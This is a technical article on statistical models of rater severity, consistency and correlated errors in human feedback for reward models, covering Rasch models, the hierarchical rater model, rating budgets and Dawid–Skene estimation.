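Adding the same constant c to every rater's severity and every response's quality leaves every probability in the model unchanged, so no number of ratings can determine c. Analysts have to choose a value, usually by making the severities sum to zero. A rater with a severity of zero is therefore average for that group. If the whole group is harsh, its average member still gets a zero, and the quality estimates for the responses are too low.

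Rankings don't change, because every response's score shifts by the same constant. The general level of severity matters when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as releasing only responses that score at least 3, or combines scores from two workforces that rated no responses in common. If one contractor's raters are all strict and another's are all lenient, centring each group's severity on zero hides the difference.

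Analysts can set the level by anchoring, which means holding some values fixed at figures obtained elsewhere. The Council of Europe chapter recommends benchmark ratings when there is reason to think a whole group of raters has been too harsh or too lenient.

Sachdeva and Boudol anchored each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the severity of the nine LLMs. A severe rater here gives lower scores for hatefulness and so flags fewer comments. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, with estimates between −0.18 and −1.27 logits. Centring the LLMs on their own average would have made some look severe and others lenient, hiding the tendency they shared.

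The anchor in this case was the judgement of other raters. This comparison shows that the LLMs flag comments more readily than people do, but it doesn't show whether people flag too few comments or the LLMs flag too many.

### Why severity cancels in comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and here severity usually has no effect. Suppose rater j judges response a to be worth θ_a − ρ_j and response b to be worth θ_b − ρ_j. The difference is

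(θ_a − ρ_j) − (θ_b − ρ_j) = θ_a − θ_b

If a has quality 2 and b has quality 1, a severe rater with ρ = 1 sees them as 1 and 0, and a lenient rater with ρ = −1 sees them as 3 and 2. Both see a gap of 1 and prefer a to b 73% of the time. Differences in severity cancel out in comparisons, so no one has to estimate or correct for them, which is a good reason to collect comparisons.

The cancellation requires the same rater to judge both responses. Some developers collect scores and turn them into preference pairs afterwards. If the two scores come from different raters, the difference in severity stays in:

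(θ_a − ρ_1) − (θ_b − ρ_2) = θ_a − θ_b − (ρ_1 − ρ_2)

In the earlier example, comparing the lenient rater's 3.40 for a with the severe rater's 2.98 for b would produce the label "a is better", although b is better by a full logit. Developers should correct the scores for severity before pairing them, or pair only scores from the same rater. Severity can also matter when raters have the option to mark both responses as bad, since strict raters will choose it more often.

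Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested a related correction on a reward model and shows the effect of this cancellation in practice. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method takes the reward r that an existing model gives to a response and converts it into a prediction of the score that rater j would give:

score = α_j · r + β_j + random error

The offset β_j is high for a lenient rater and low for a severe one. The slope α_j is the number of points the rater's score rises per unit of reward, so it is small for someone who uses only a narrow part of the scale.

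With few ratings per person, separate estimates of α_j and β_j are unreliable. PEBS therefore pulls each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

ω_j = (variance between raters) / (variance between raters + sampling variance for rater j)

Suppose a rater's offset appears to be 20 points above average, and both variances are 100. The weight is then 0.5, so the method uses an offset of 10 points. With four times as many ratings, the sampling variance falls to 25, the weight rises to 0.8, and the offset becomes 16 points.

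Raj applied this to 1,394 raters in PRISM, who scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. With one slope and one offset for everyone, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.52 points. Separate estimates for each rater reduced it to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it further to 23.33, 8.58% below the starting figure. When the method was fitted to a rater's earlier scores and used to predict later ones, the improvement was 7.55%, so people's scoring habits were fairly stable over the study.

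Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, which was most of the gain. Much of that reduction would remain even if the rewards were shuffled among the responses. Knowing that a person tends to give high scores helps to predict that person's next score, but doesn't help to determine which response is better.

The reward model predicted which of two responses a rater preferred with 68.34% accuracy both before and after the PEBS correction. Raj proves that the correction can't change this accuracy when all the slopes are positive, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order of two scores. One of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, but this didn't affect the result.

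The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons did improve, by 5.7%, but the loss for the typical comparison almost didn't change. Raj attributes the improvement mainly to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when one rater scores both responses, so the slopes are a more likely explanation. On MultiPref, where the labels are comparisons, PEBS reduced prediction error by only 0.47%, although a formula based on the spread of rater effects had predicted about 18%. Raj attributes this gap to the formula's assumption that rater effects are normally distributed. The cancellation of severity would also explain the small gain.

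Raj reports larger gains from relabeling preference pairs with the corrected rewards and then training a new policy on them. With one Mistral model, accuracy on comparisons from unseen raters rose by 12.9 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the retrained policy is a new model and not a rescaled version of the old one.

PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat a common correction, and with about three it does worse. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters, probably including people whose habits really are unusual. Raters in PRISM rarely scored the same responses, so comparing their severity depends on the reward model. If the model overrates the kind of response that one person saw, that person will look too severe.

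### Interaction terms and what they can reach

A rater who is equally strict about everything does no harm in comparisons. The raters who distort comparisons are those who treat different responses differently. A model of their choices needs other terms:

log-odds that j picks a over b = κ_j(θ_a − θ_b) + λ_j(x_a − x_b) + π_j · f

The discrimination κ_j measures how sharply rater j distinguishes good responses from bad ones. λ_j is how much rater j favours the attribute x, which might be 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter. The last term is a position preference, with f equal to 1 when a appears first and −1 when b does.

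Suppose again that a is better by one logit. A rater with κ = 1 and no other habits picks it 73% of the time. This becomes 88% if κ is 2 and 56% if κ is 0.25, so an undiscriminating rater adds noise without favouring any kind of response. Now suppose κ is 1, b is the longer response and the rater has a λ of 1.5 for length. The log-odds become 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the rater picks the better response only 38% of the time.

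With a position preference of 0.5, raters choose response a 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, almost the same as without the preference, so developers can remove most of the harm by randomising the order. They can also measure the preference, even if every rater has it, because the same response can appear in either position. Length is harder to deal with because changing a response's length usually changes other things about it too.

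Terms such as λ_j are interactions, because the effect of an attribute depends on the rater. In psychometrics, the study of such effects is called differential rater functioning. For scored data, the analyst adds a term φ_jg to the many-facet model for each combination of rater j and group of responses g:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − φ_jg − τ_k

A positive φ_jg means the rater is harsher on that group than on others. The usual procedure is to estimate the ordinary terms first, hold them fixed, and then examine the variation they leave unexplained. Testing every combination of rater and group will turn up some differences by chance, so a difference predicted in advance is more convincing than one found by searching.

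In the German test, 18.5% of rater-criterion combinations deviated substantially, far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A rater could be harsh about language but lenient about content, which a single severity figure per rater does not capture. Developers who ask for separate scores for accuracy and style should expect the same problem.

The Council of Europe chapter also tests whether raters treated men and women differently, since the writers' names were on the essays. No rater differed significantly from the others in this respect. But women scored 0.66 logits higher overall, and the ratings can't show whether they wrote better or every rater favoured them. The chapter concludes that the women wrote better, citing earlier research that found a small female advantage in essay writing. That research supports the direction of the gap but doesn't rule out that rater bias contributed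 to it.

The same difficulty applies to λ_j. Interaction terms can show that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but a preference that all raters share goes into the estimated quality of long answers. Movva and colleagues used an interaction of this kind to estimate that raters in Community Alignment differ widely in their preference for lists. Their estimate describes the spread of that preference well, but it can't show what the average preference ought to be.

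Anchoring the scale to human ratings reveals deviations that the LLMs share. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comments' hatefulness fixed by human ratings and added a term to their model for each combination of LLM and target group. Of the 126 combinations, 82 showed a statistically significant deviation. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general severity. If the model had been fitted to the LLMs' ratings alone, this shared tendency would have made those comments look more hateful. The comparison doesn't show whether the LLMs or the people had the better standard for these comments.

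Interaction terms also need a lot of data. The Council of Europe chapter cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 ratings for each element being estimated. Most PRISM raters made fewer comparisons than that, and many of those comparisons won't involve the attribute in question. Shrinking individual estimates towards the average, as PEBS does for offsets and slopes, would help when data are sparse, but most raters' estimates would end up close to the average.

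Psychometricians disagree about how far to extend the many-facet Rasch model. Those in the Rasch tradition investigate raters who don't fit the model. They object to adding a discrimination parameter for each rater because it gives up useful properties, such as the guarantee that total scores contain all the information needed to estimate quality. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) argue in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the standard assumption that all raters are equally consistent may be unrealistic, and they add discrimination, biases towards particular subjects and changes over time. Their approach seems more useful for training a reward model, where the aim is to extract as much as possible from imperfect labels, if there are enough ratings per person to support it.

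Their model also uses the order in which a rater worked. A very good response may make the next one look worse, and a tired rater may gradually stop noticing differences. A developer with timestamped data could estimate both effects. But Mignemi and colleagues assume that each rater's biases towards particular subjects average zero and are independent of other raters' biases, so their model describes rater-specific error but not shared error.

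## Counting several ratings of the same response

The many-facet Rasch model counts every rating as a separate piece of evidence. This overstates the evidence when several raters score the same response, because they all react to the same text. Suppose an AI model usually gets astronomy questions right but names the wrong planet this time. Ten careful raters correctly give the response a low score. But they have seen only one answer, and an untypical one, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the AI model answers in general.

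Ratings of the same response can be correlated even when no rater is wrong. This matters when developers use ratings to decide which of two AI models is better, and when they train a reward model. The InstructGPT paper, for example, reported that correlated comparisons from the same ranking made its reward model overfit.

Psychometricians studied this problem for exams, and their terms are easy to apply here. The student corresponds to the AI model, the exam question to the prompt, and the student's answer to the response. The ideal rating is the score an unbiased, perfectly consistent rater would give, so it represents the true quality of one response.

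### Splitting the error into parts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, treats a rating as a sum of several parts and estimates how much each part varies. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, set out a simple version with three layers:

- θ is the AI model's general quality.
- ξ is the ideal rating of one response. It varies around θ with variance σ²_ξ.
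- X is the score a rater gives. It varies around ξ with variance σ²_X.

If the AI model answers J prompts (J counted raters in an earlier formula) and R raters score each response, the average score misses θ with variance

σ²_ξ/J + σ²_X/(JR)

More raters shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. With both variances equal to 1, the error variance is:

| Number of ratings | All on one response | One each on different prompts |
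|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

With a single prompt, the error variance never falls below 1, so the effective number of raters never exceeds two.

Analysts usually estimate the variances from a pilot in which several raters score the same responses, then use the formula to compare different numbers of raters and prompts. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for essays. Students needed at least four prompts per type of task to reach the target reliability with one human rater, but two prompts were enough with two raters. In the simple formula, two doubly rated essays can be more reliable than three singly rated ones only if σ²_X is more than twice σ²_ξ, so inconsistency between raters was probably the larger problem there. LLM raters' scores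 varied less than people's but were less reliable in the same designs.

The same calculation works for LLM judges, where extra ratings require only computing time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses it to choose how many items, prompt wordings and repeated runs to use. The paper recommends a small pilot but warns that the results depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

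### How the many-facet model overstates precision

The many-facet model, which predicts a score from quality, difficulty, severity and a threshold, has no layer for ξ, so it treats all JR ratings as independent once θ and the other terms are known. In the simple variance model, this means using the last column of the table for ratings that belong in the middle one. With a hundred raters and one prompt, an analyst would report a standard error of 0.14 when the real one is about 1.

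Patz and colleagues cite a proof by their coauthor Louis Mariano that precision under the many-facet model grows without limit as raters are added, even if the student answers no more questions. They also cite simulations by Donoghue and Hombo in which the standard errors were already much too small with two raters per answer. In *The Rater Bundle Model*, Wilson and Hoskens (2001) likewise object that the many-facet model understates measurement error and overstates reliability.

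The problem is much smaller when θ stands for a single response, as in the earlier example of a lenient and a severe rater, because extra raters then add information about θ.

### The hierarchical rater model

The hierarchical rater model adds the missing layer. Its first stage predicts the unobserved ideal rating ξ instead of the score a rater gives. This stage uses the Rasch formula for ratings without the severity term, and its thresholds can differ between prompts.

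The second stage describes how rater r turns an ideal rating ξ into an observed score k. The probability of each score is proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − φ_r)² / (2ψ_r²))

A severe rater has a negative φ_r, and an inconsistent one has a large ψ_r. If φ_r is below −0.5, the rater's most likely score is lower than the ideal rating. For each rater, these probabilities form a matrix with a row for every ideal rating and a column for every observed score. The table gives the row for an ideal rating of 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, calculated from the estimates for three raters of a Florida mathematics test.

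| Rater | φ | ψ | Gives 0 or 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.25 | 0.72 | 3% | 32% | 52% | 12% |
| 13 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0% | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| 38 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

More ratings of a response make its ideal rating more certain. Once the ideal rating is certain, further ratings of that response add no information about θ, so the standard error of θ can't fall below the value it would have if the ideal ratings were known.

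Patz and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data, with 500 students, five questions and three raters who each scored every answer. They reported 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The hierarchical model's intervals contained the true value of every parameter, while the many-facet model's intervals contained only two of the five true question difficulties.

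For the student of median ability, the many-facet interval was 1.26 logits wide and the hierarchical interval was 2.18, which correspond to standard errors of roughly 0.32 and 0.56. Among the five students with published results, the hierarchical intervals contained every student's true ability, while the many-facet intervals missed those of the strongest and weakest students. Two of the simulated raters were inconsistent, which pulled the scores of extreme answers towards the middle. The many-facet model has no term for inconsistency, so it did not correct for this effect and underestimated the differences between students.

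The team generated these data from the hierarchical model, so its advantage is unsurprising. The Florida data are a better test. In that study, 38 raters scored 557 fifth-graders' answers to 11 questions, with six ratings per answer. The team published intervals for five students under three amounts of data:

| Questions | Ratings per answer | Ratings per student | Average interval width | Approximate standard error |
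|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.47 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 2 | 22 | 1.71 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 6 | 66 | 1.69 | 0.43 |

Going from three questions to eleven cut the average interval width by almost a third. Tripling the number of ratings per answer barely changed it, and one student's interval widened from 1.26 to 1.50. Patz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra raters disagreed about that student's work. For the extra ratings, raters also scored whole booklets or blocks of questions instead of single questions. Five students are too few to show how often extra ratings make an estimate less certain.

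The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida data far better. It scored 35,198 on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, compared with 55,667 for the many-facet model. A difference of 10 already counts as strong evidence. But the hierarchical model adds both a consistency parameter for each rater and the ideal ratings, and the comparison doesn't show how much each improved the fit.

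### Alternatives and an objection

Wilson and Hoskens's rater bundle model treats all the ratings of one answer as a bundle and adds terms for the dependence between them, such as an unusually strong tendency for two particular raters to agree. According to Patz and colleagues, this works well for a few specific dependencies, but the hierarchical model is more practical when each answer has many ratings. *Rater effect comparability in local independence and rater bundle models* (2014) reports that a bundle model diagnosed severe and lenient raters more accurately than a Rasch model that assumed independence, but that the two models gave consistent results for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

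Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, replies that the right model depends on the role raters are meant to play. If they are independent experts with their own views, every rating adds information, and the many-facet model is appropriate. If they are scoring machines that should all produce the same number, extra ratings only check whether they do. Linacre writes that in practice raters are told both to use their expertise and to conform.

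The distinction is useful for AI feedback, where raters may be judging a fact or expressing a taste. But it doesn't make the many-facet standard error valid for an AI model's general quality, because even ten independent experts rating the same response have seen only one example of the model's work.

Linacre's criticism of the second stage is more persuasive. If a response deserves the top score, a very lenient rater's most likely score would be above the top of the scale. The hierarchical model leaves out these impossible scores instead of adding their probability to the top category. Linacre argues that this makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are and severe raters more severe.

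### More raters or more prompts

For a fixed number of ratings, JR is constant, so the second term of the error formula is too. The first term is smallest when every rating goes to a different prompt. Extra raters make sense if new prompts are expensive. If preparing a prompt and its response costs as much as s ratings, the best number of raters per response is

R = √(s · σ²_X / σ²_ξ)

With equal variances and s = 4, that is two raters.

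*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for tests that compare two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. It proves that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items is more likely to identify the better classifier than a majority vote on fewer items. If each label is right 80% of the time, a vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers 1.32 times as large. The gap would have to be about √3, or 1.73, times as large to make up for having a third as many items.

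The theorem assumes that labels on an item are independent and right more often than not. It defines the right answer as the majority view of the whole crowd, so an error that most of the crowd shares counts as correct. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the same advice with real ratings. In it, studies with one rating per item ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents.

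Other research supports using more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget. In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what evaluations measure. With one label per item, researchers can estimate which answer usually wins, but not whether raters split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5 on a particular item. Metrics that compare the full distribution of ratings need many raters per item.

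Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, also took account of raters' habits. A rater who is harsh on one item is often harsh on the next, and more items don't average this out if the same people score them all. If severity has variance σ²_s, it adds σ²_s/R to the error however many prompts there are. (It cancels when the same raters score both AI models.)

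The team resampled real ratings to create a reference set and two simulated models. One model reproduced human ratings, and the other did the same but with 30% of its ratings replaced at random. The team then looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the two models apart, once with new raters for each item and once with the same raters for all items. The table gives that budget and, in brackets, the number of ratings per item that worked best.

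| Dataset | What the metric compares | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | Most common label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | Spread of labels | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity (online comments) | Most common label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity (online comments) | Spread of labels | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

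Keeping the same raters raised the required budget on the toxicity data up to fivefold, though the ratios are approximate because the experiment covered only nine budgets. On DICES, the budgets in the table stayed the same, but the evidence became weaker. For the most common label, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were involved) rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

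Pandita and colleagues advise developers to consider collecting more ratings per item. Their results support this for metrics that compare the spread of labels, but one rating per item remained best for metrics based on the most common label on the toxicity data. Their simulated models rate the same fixed items. When AI models write their own responses, those responses vary by chance, which makes extra prompts more valuable than these simulations suggest.

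None of these studies trained a reward model. Dorner and Hardt cite earlier work in which fine-tuning language models worked better with single labels on more examples, though repeated labels helped some simpler learners when the labels were very noisy. A sensible plan for a reward model is therefore to spend most of the budget on different prompts and have many identified raters label a smaller set, so the developer can estimate the variances.

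### The ideal rating is a consensus

The hierarchical model infers the ideal rating from the raters' pooled scores, and Patz and colleagues acknowledge that it is essentially a "consensus rating". Compared only with others who scored single questions, rater 36 in the Florida study looked almost perfectly consistent, with a ψ of 0.05. When the team added ratings from the other working arrangements, the estimate rose to 0.37. Rater 36 had worked in only one arrangement, so that rater's scores were the same in both analyses, and the estimate rose because the consensus had changed.

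If all the raters share a trait, its effect on their ratings becomes part of the consensus. A generalizability analysis and the intraclass correlation both count this effect as a difference between responses. If every rater gives long answers an extra point, the hierarchical model includes that point in the ideal ratings of long answers, and the raters appear unbiased.

More prompts help if the shared error varies at random from one response to the next, but not if one AI model always triggers it. Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one always writes long answers and raters give those an extra half point. With one rating per response and both variances equal to 1, the model with long answers would lead by about eight standard errors after 1,000 prompts and by 25 after 10,000.

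## Dawid–Skene: estimating rater accuracy without known answers

Most reward models learn from raters' choices, which are categories rather than numbers on a scale. The standard model for such labels is a form of latent class analysis. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed this model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate each clinician's error rates from patient records when the true answers are unknown.

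In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) discuss the method's relevance to the human feedback used to train language models in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*.

### Confusion matrices and conditional independence

The model gives each item a hidden true class, and q_k is the share of items in class k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C_j(k, m) is the probability that the rater answers m when the true class is k. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct answer. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) fits the model to the anaesthetists' ratings and estimates that the first anaesthetist rated 86% of class 1 patients correctly and put 10% of them in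 class 2.

The key assumption is conditional independence: given the true class, one rater's label carries no information about another's. The probability of a set of labels on one item is then

P(labels) = Σ_k q_k · Π_j C_j(k, label from j)

The sum is over the possible true classes, and the product is over the raters. Dividing one class's term by the sum gives the probability that the item belongs to that class.

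The original data already fit this assumption poorly. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the model treats the three ratings as separate evidence. If that anaesthetist misread the same detail each time, the model counts one mistake three times.

With K categories, each matrix has K(K − 1) free entries. On the anaesthetists' four-point scale, the model therefore has to estimate 60 error rates for five people from only 315 ratings. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full model often overfits small datasets. They also describe a version with one parameter per rater, in which rater j is right with probability p_j whatever the true class and, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the other classes.

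### The algorithm on a small table

Analysts could easily calculate the raters' accuracies if they knew the true classes, or estimate the true classes if they knew the accuracies. Since they know neither, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two steps.

Suppose raters A, B and C all judge the same 100 comparisons, and each of the two classes is correct half the time. The second column below gives the data, and the last two columns give the algorithm's results for the one-parameter version.

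| Picks | Comparisons | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Same, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A alone disagrees | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| B alone disagrees | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| C alone disagrees | 21 | 87% | 90% |

1. Start from the majority vote. A matches it on 87 comparisons, and B and C match it on 79 each, so the starting accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
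2. In the expectation step, calculate how likely each answer is. When A alone disagrees, one possibility is that A is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. The other is that A is right and both others are wrong, with probability 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.081/(0.081 + 0.038), or 68%.
3. In the maximisation step, recalculate each rater's accuracy as the expected share of correct picks. For A this is 0.99 × 45 + 0.32 × 13 + 0.87 × 42, or about 85 out of 100. B and C drop to about 74.
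4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

B and C disagree with each other on 42 comparisons, more often than either disagrees with A, so their estimated accuracies keep falling. From the seventh round on, the estimates imply that A is more likely to be right when A disagrees with both B and C. The estimates settle at 90% for A and 70% for each of the others.

The resulting decision is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is log(p_j/(1 − p_j)). Rater A has a weight of 2.20, while B and C have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so A outvotes them. A rater with 50% accuracy has zero weight, and a less accurate rater has a negative weight.

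The full version works the same way but recalculates every entry of each confusion matrix, along with the class shares q_k. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", although it can settle on a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. Li and Yu developed a simpler scheme that repeatedly reweights a majority vote. In their experiments it was at least as accurate as the leading alternatives and about a hundred times faster.

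### What the true class means for a comparison

When raters compare two responses, the true class is which response is better. In matters of taste, neither may be better, but the algorithm still picks one. It sorts the comparisons into the two classes that best explain the raters' agreement, so the "true" class is a consensus, like the ideal rating in the hierarchical rater model.

The analyst also has to name the two classes. If a dataset always stores the winning response first, every label is "first" and tells the algorithm nothing about rater accuracy. If a stronger model's response always comes first, a rater who clicks the first response without reading will often be right. Randomly naming one response a and the other b solves both problems. It also makes the classes equally common and each rater equally accurate on both, so the one-parameter version is sufficient.

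The on-screen order of the responses needs its own randomisation, separately for each rater. If every rater sees response a first, those who favour the first response will tend to agree on a even when it is worse. When each rater's order is drawn independently, the same habit causes independent errors, which the Dawid–Skene model can handle.

### Recovering accuracy from agreement

With two equally common classes, a short calculation shows where the accuracy estimates come from. Code each pick as +1 for response a and −1 for response b, and let a_j = 2p_j − 1. This quantity is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Let c_ij be the average product of the picks of raters i and j, which equals twice their agreement rate minus one. For comparisons in random order, this is the same as kappa. If the raters' errors are independent,

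c_ij = a_i · a_j

Two raters provide one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three raters provide three equations, and the solution for the first rater is

a_1 = √(c_12 · c_13 / c_23)

In the table above, A agrees with each of the others on 66% of comparisons, and B and C agree on 58%. The values of c are therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. These give a_A = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, which matches the algorithm's answer.

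A negative square root would fit equally well, because reversing the true answer to every comparison and replacing each accuracy p_j with 1 − p_j leaves every agreement rate the same. Analysts rule out the negative root by assuming that raters are mostly better than chance.

### Two raters who share a trait

Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, every pair agrees on 68% of comparisons, every c is 0.36, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 80% for each rater.

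Suppose next that raters 1 and 2 share a trait, such as a liking for long answers. Each is still right 80% of the time, but their mistakes now tend to fall on the same comparisons. They are both wrong on 9% of comparisons instead of 4%, and both right on 69% instead of 64%. Their agreement rises to 78% and c_12 to 0.56, while the other two values stay at 0.36. The formula now gives

a_1 = a_2 = √(0.56 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.748

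a_3 = √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.56) = 0.481

Dawid–Skene estimates an accuracy of 87.4% for the two raters who share the trait and 74.1% for the independent one, although all three are equally accurate.

With three raters, three accuracies can reproduce the three pairwise agreement rates exactly. Those rates also determine how often each rater disagrees with the other two, so no check on the same labels can reveal a problem.

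The error makes the estimated answers overconfident. When rater 3 disagrees with the other two, the method estimates a 94% probability that the pair is right, but the correct probability is 66%. If a developer trains a reward model on these probabilities instead of on hard labels, the target for such comparisons is a reward gap of 2.8 in favour of the pair's choice, when it should be 0.65.

In this example the method still picks the same answers as a majority vote, but stronger dependence can make it pick worse ones. Suppose two of five raters copy their picks from the same AI assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and the other three judge independently with the same accuracy. The best-fitting solution treats the copied picks as the true answers, so it estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the independent raters' at 68%. The method is then right 80% of the time, while a majority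 vote would be right 89.6%.

If all the raters share the trait, none of them stands out as better or worse, but every accuracy estimate is too high. In the earlier voting example, the raters agree 64.8% of the time, and the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, although their true accuracy is 72%.

Raters can also make correlated errors without sharing a trait, because some comparisons are harder than others. If three raters are right 90% of the time on easy comparisons and 70% on equally many hard ones, the formula gives 81.6% when the average is 80%, a much smaller error. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid–Skene misses features of real rating data and that this biases the training that follows. They add effects for each item's difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily raters can guess the answer.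 *Whose Vote Should Count More*, an earlier paper on image labels, estimates each image's difficulty alongside each labeller's expertise. A difficulty term accounts for comparisons that make raters less reliable, but not for the direction in which a shared trait biases them.

### The same failure in medical testing

Biostatisticians know this problem well because they use the same model to evaluate diagnostic tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. They use it to estimate how common the disease is, along with each test's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

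Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas showing how, with three tests, the method turns associations among pairs and triples of test results into estimates of prevalence and accuracy. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of results, and the shares of seven patterns determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns: one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. It can therefore usually fit the data exactly, as in the example with three raters, whether or not the tests' errors are independent. Pepe and Janes conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They want analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence using a clear definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how it produces the test results.

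*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* discusses several models that let some tests' errors be correlated, but the analyst has to choose which dependence to allow. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice also biases the estimates. With few tests, models with different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well but give different accuracy estimates, so comparing their fit may not identify the right one.

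Four or more tests leave some information for checking the model, but the checks are weak. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data based on three real examples in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. They found that standard fit tests often miss important violations of independence at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies. Some fit tests also became unreliable when many patterns of results were rare, though a simulation-based version (a parametric bootstrap) reduced this problem.

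Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, ran a much larger simulation. They created data for four tests, of which tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors among diseased patients, in 504 scenarios with up to 5,000 patients. Then they fitted the model that assumes independence and applied three common checks:

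| Check | Found some misfit | Flagged tests 1 and 2 (correct) | Flagged tests 3 and 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 74.3% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| G² statistic | 64.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² statistic | 67.5% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

The checks usually detected a problem but identified the wrong pair of tests far more often than the right one. The model also overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points.

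Adding a fourth rater to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose raters 3 and 4 are both independent and right 80% of the time, so c_12 is 0.56 and the other five values are 0.36. A least-squares fit estimates accuracy at about 86% for raters 1 and 2 and about 77% for raters 3 and 4. The overestimate for raters 1 and 2 accounts for most of their extra agreement, so they agree only 2 points more than the fit predicts. Raters 3 and 4 agree 3.6 points more than predicted because their accuracy is underestimated. An analyst looking for collusion or a common bias would therefore suspect raters 3 and 4, who have neither.

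An extra hidden state causes similar trouble. Statisticians evaluating rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania showed that a model with two states (infected or not) can be badly biased if patients fall into more than two. Routine fit checks could not reliably detect the violation. Preference data can easily have extra states too. In the worked vote, some comparisons trigger the trait and others don't, so the raters' picks are not independent even when we know which response is better.

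Developers usually have far more comparisons than a diagnostic study has patients, which makes model misfit easier to detect. But a larger dataset doesn't help distinguish between models that predict the same pattern of labels. Another problem with preference datasets is that few raters judge the same comparisons.

### Few labels per comparison and per rater

Dawid–Skene requires different raters to label some of the same comparisons. With one label per comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, the analyst can't calculate how often raters agree. The method also requires knowing which rater gave each label, so it can't be used on a dataset that omits rater identities, however many labels the dataset has.

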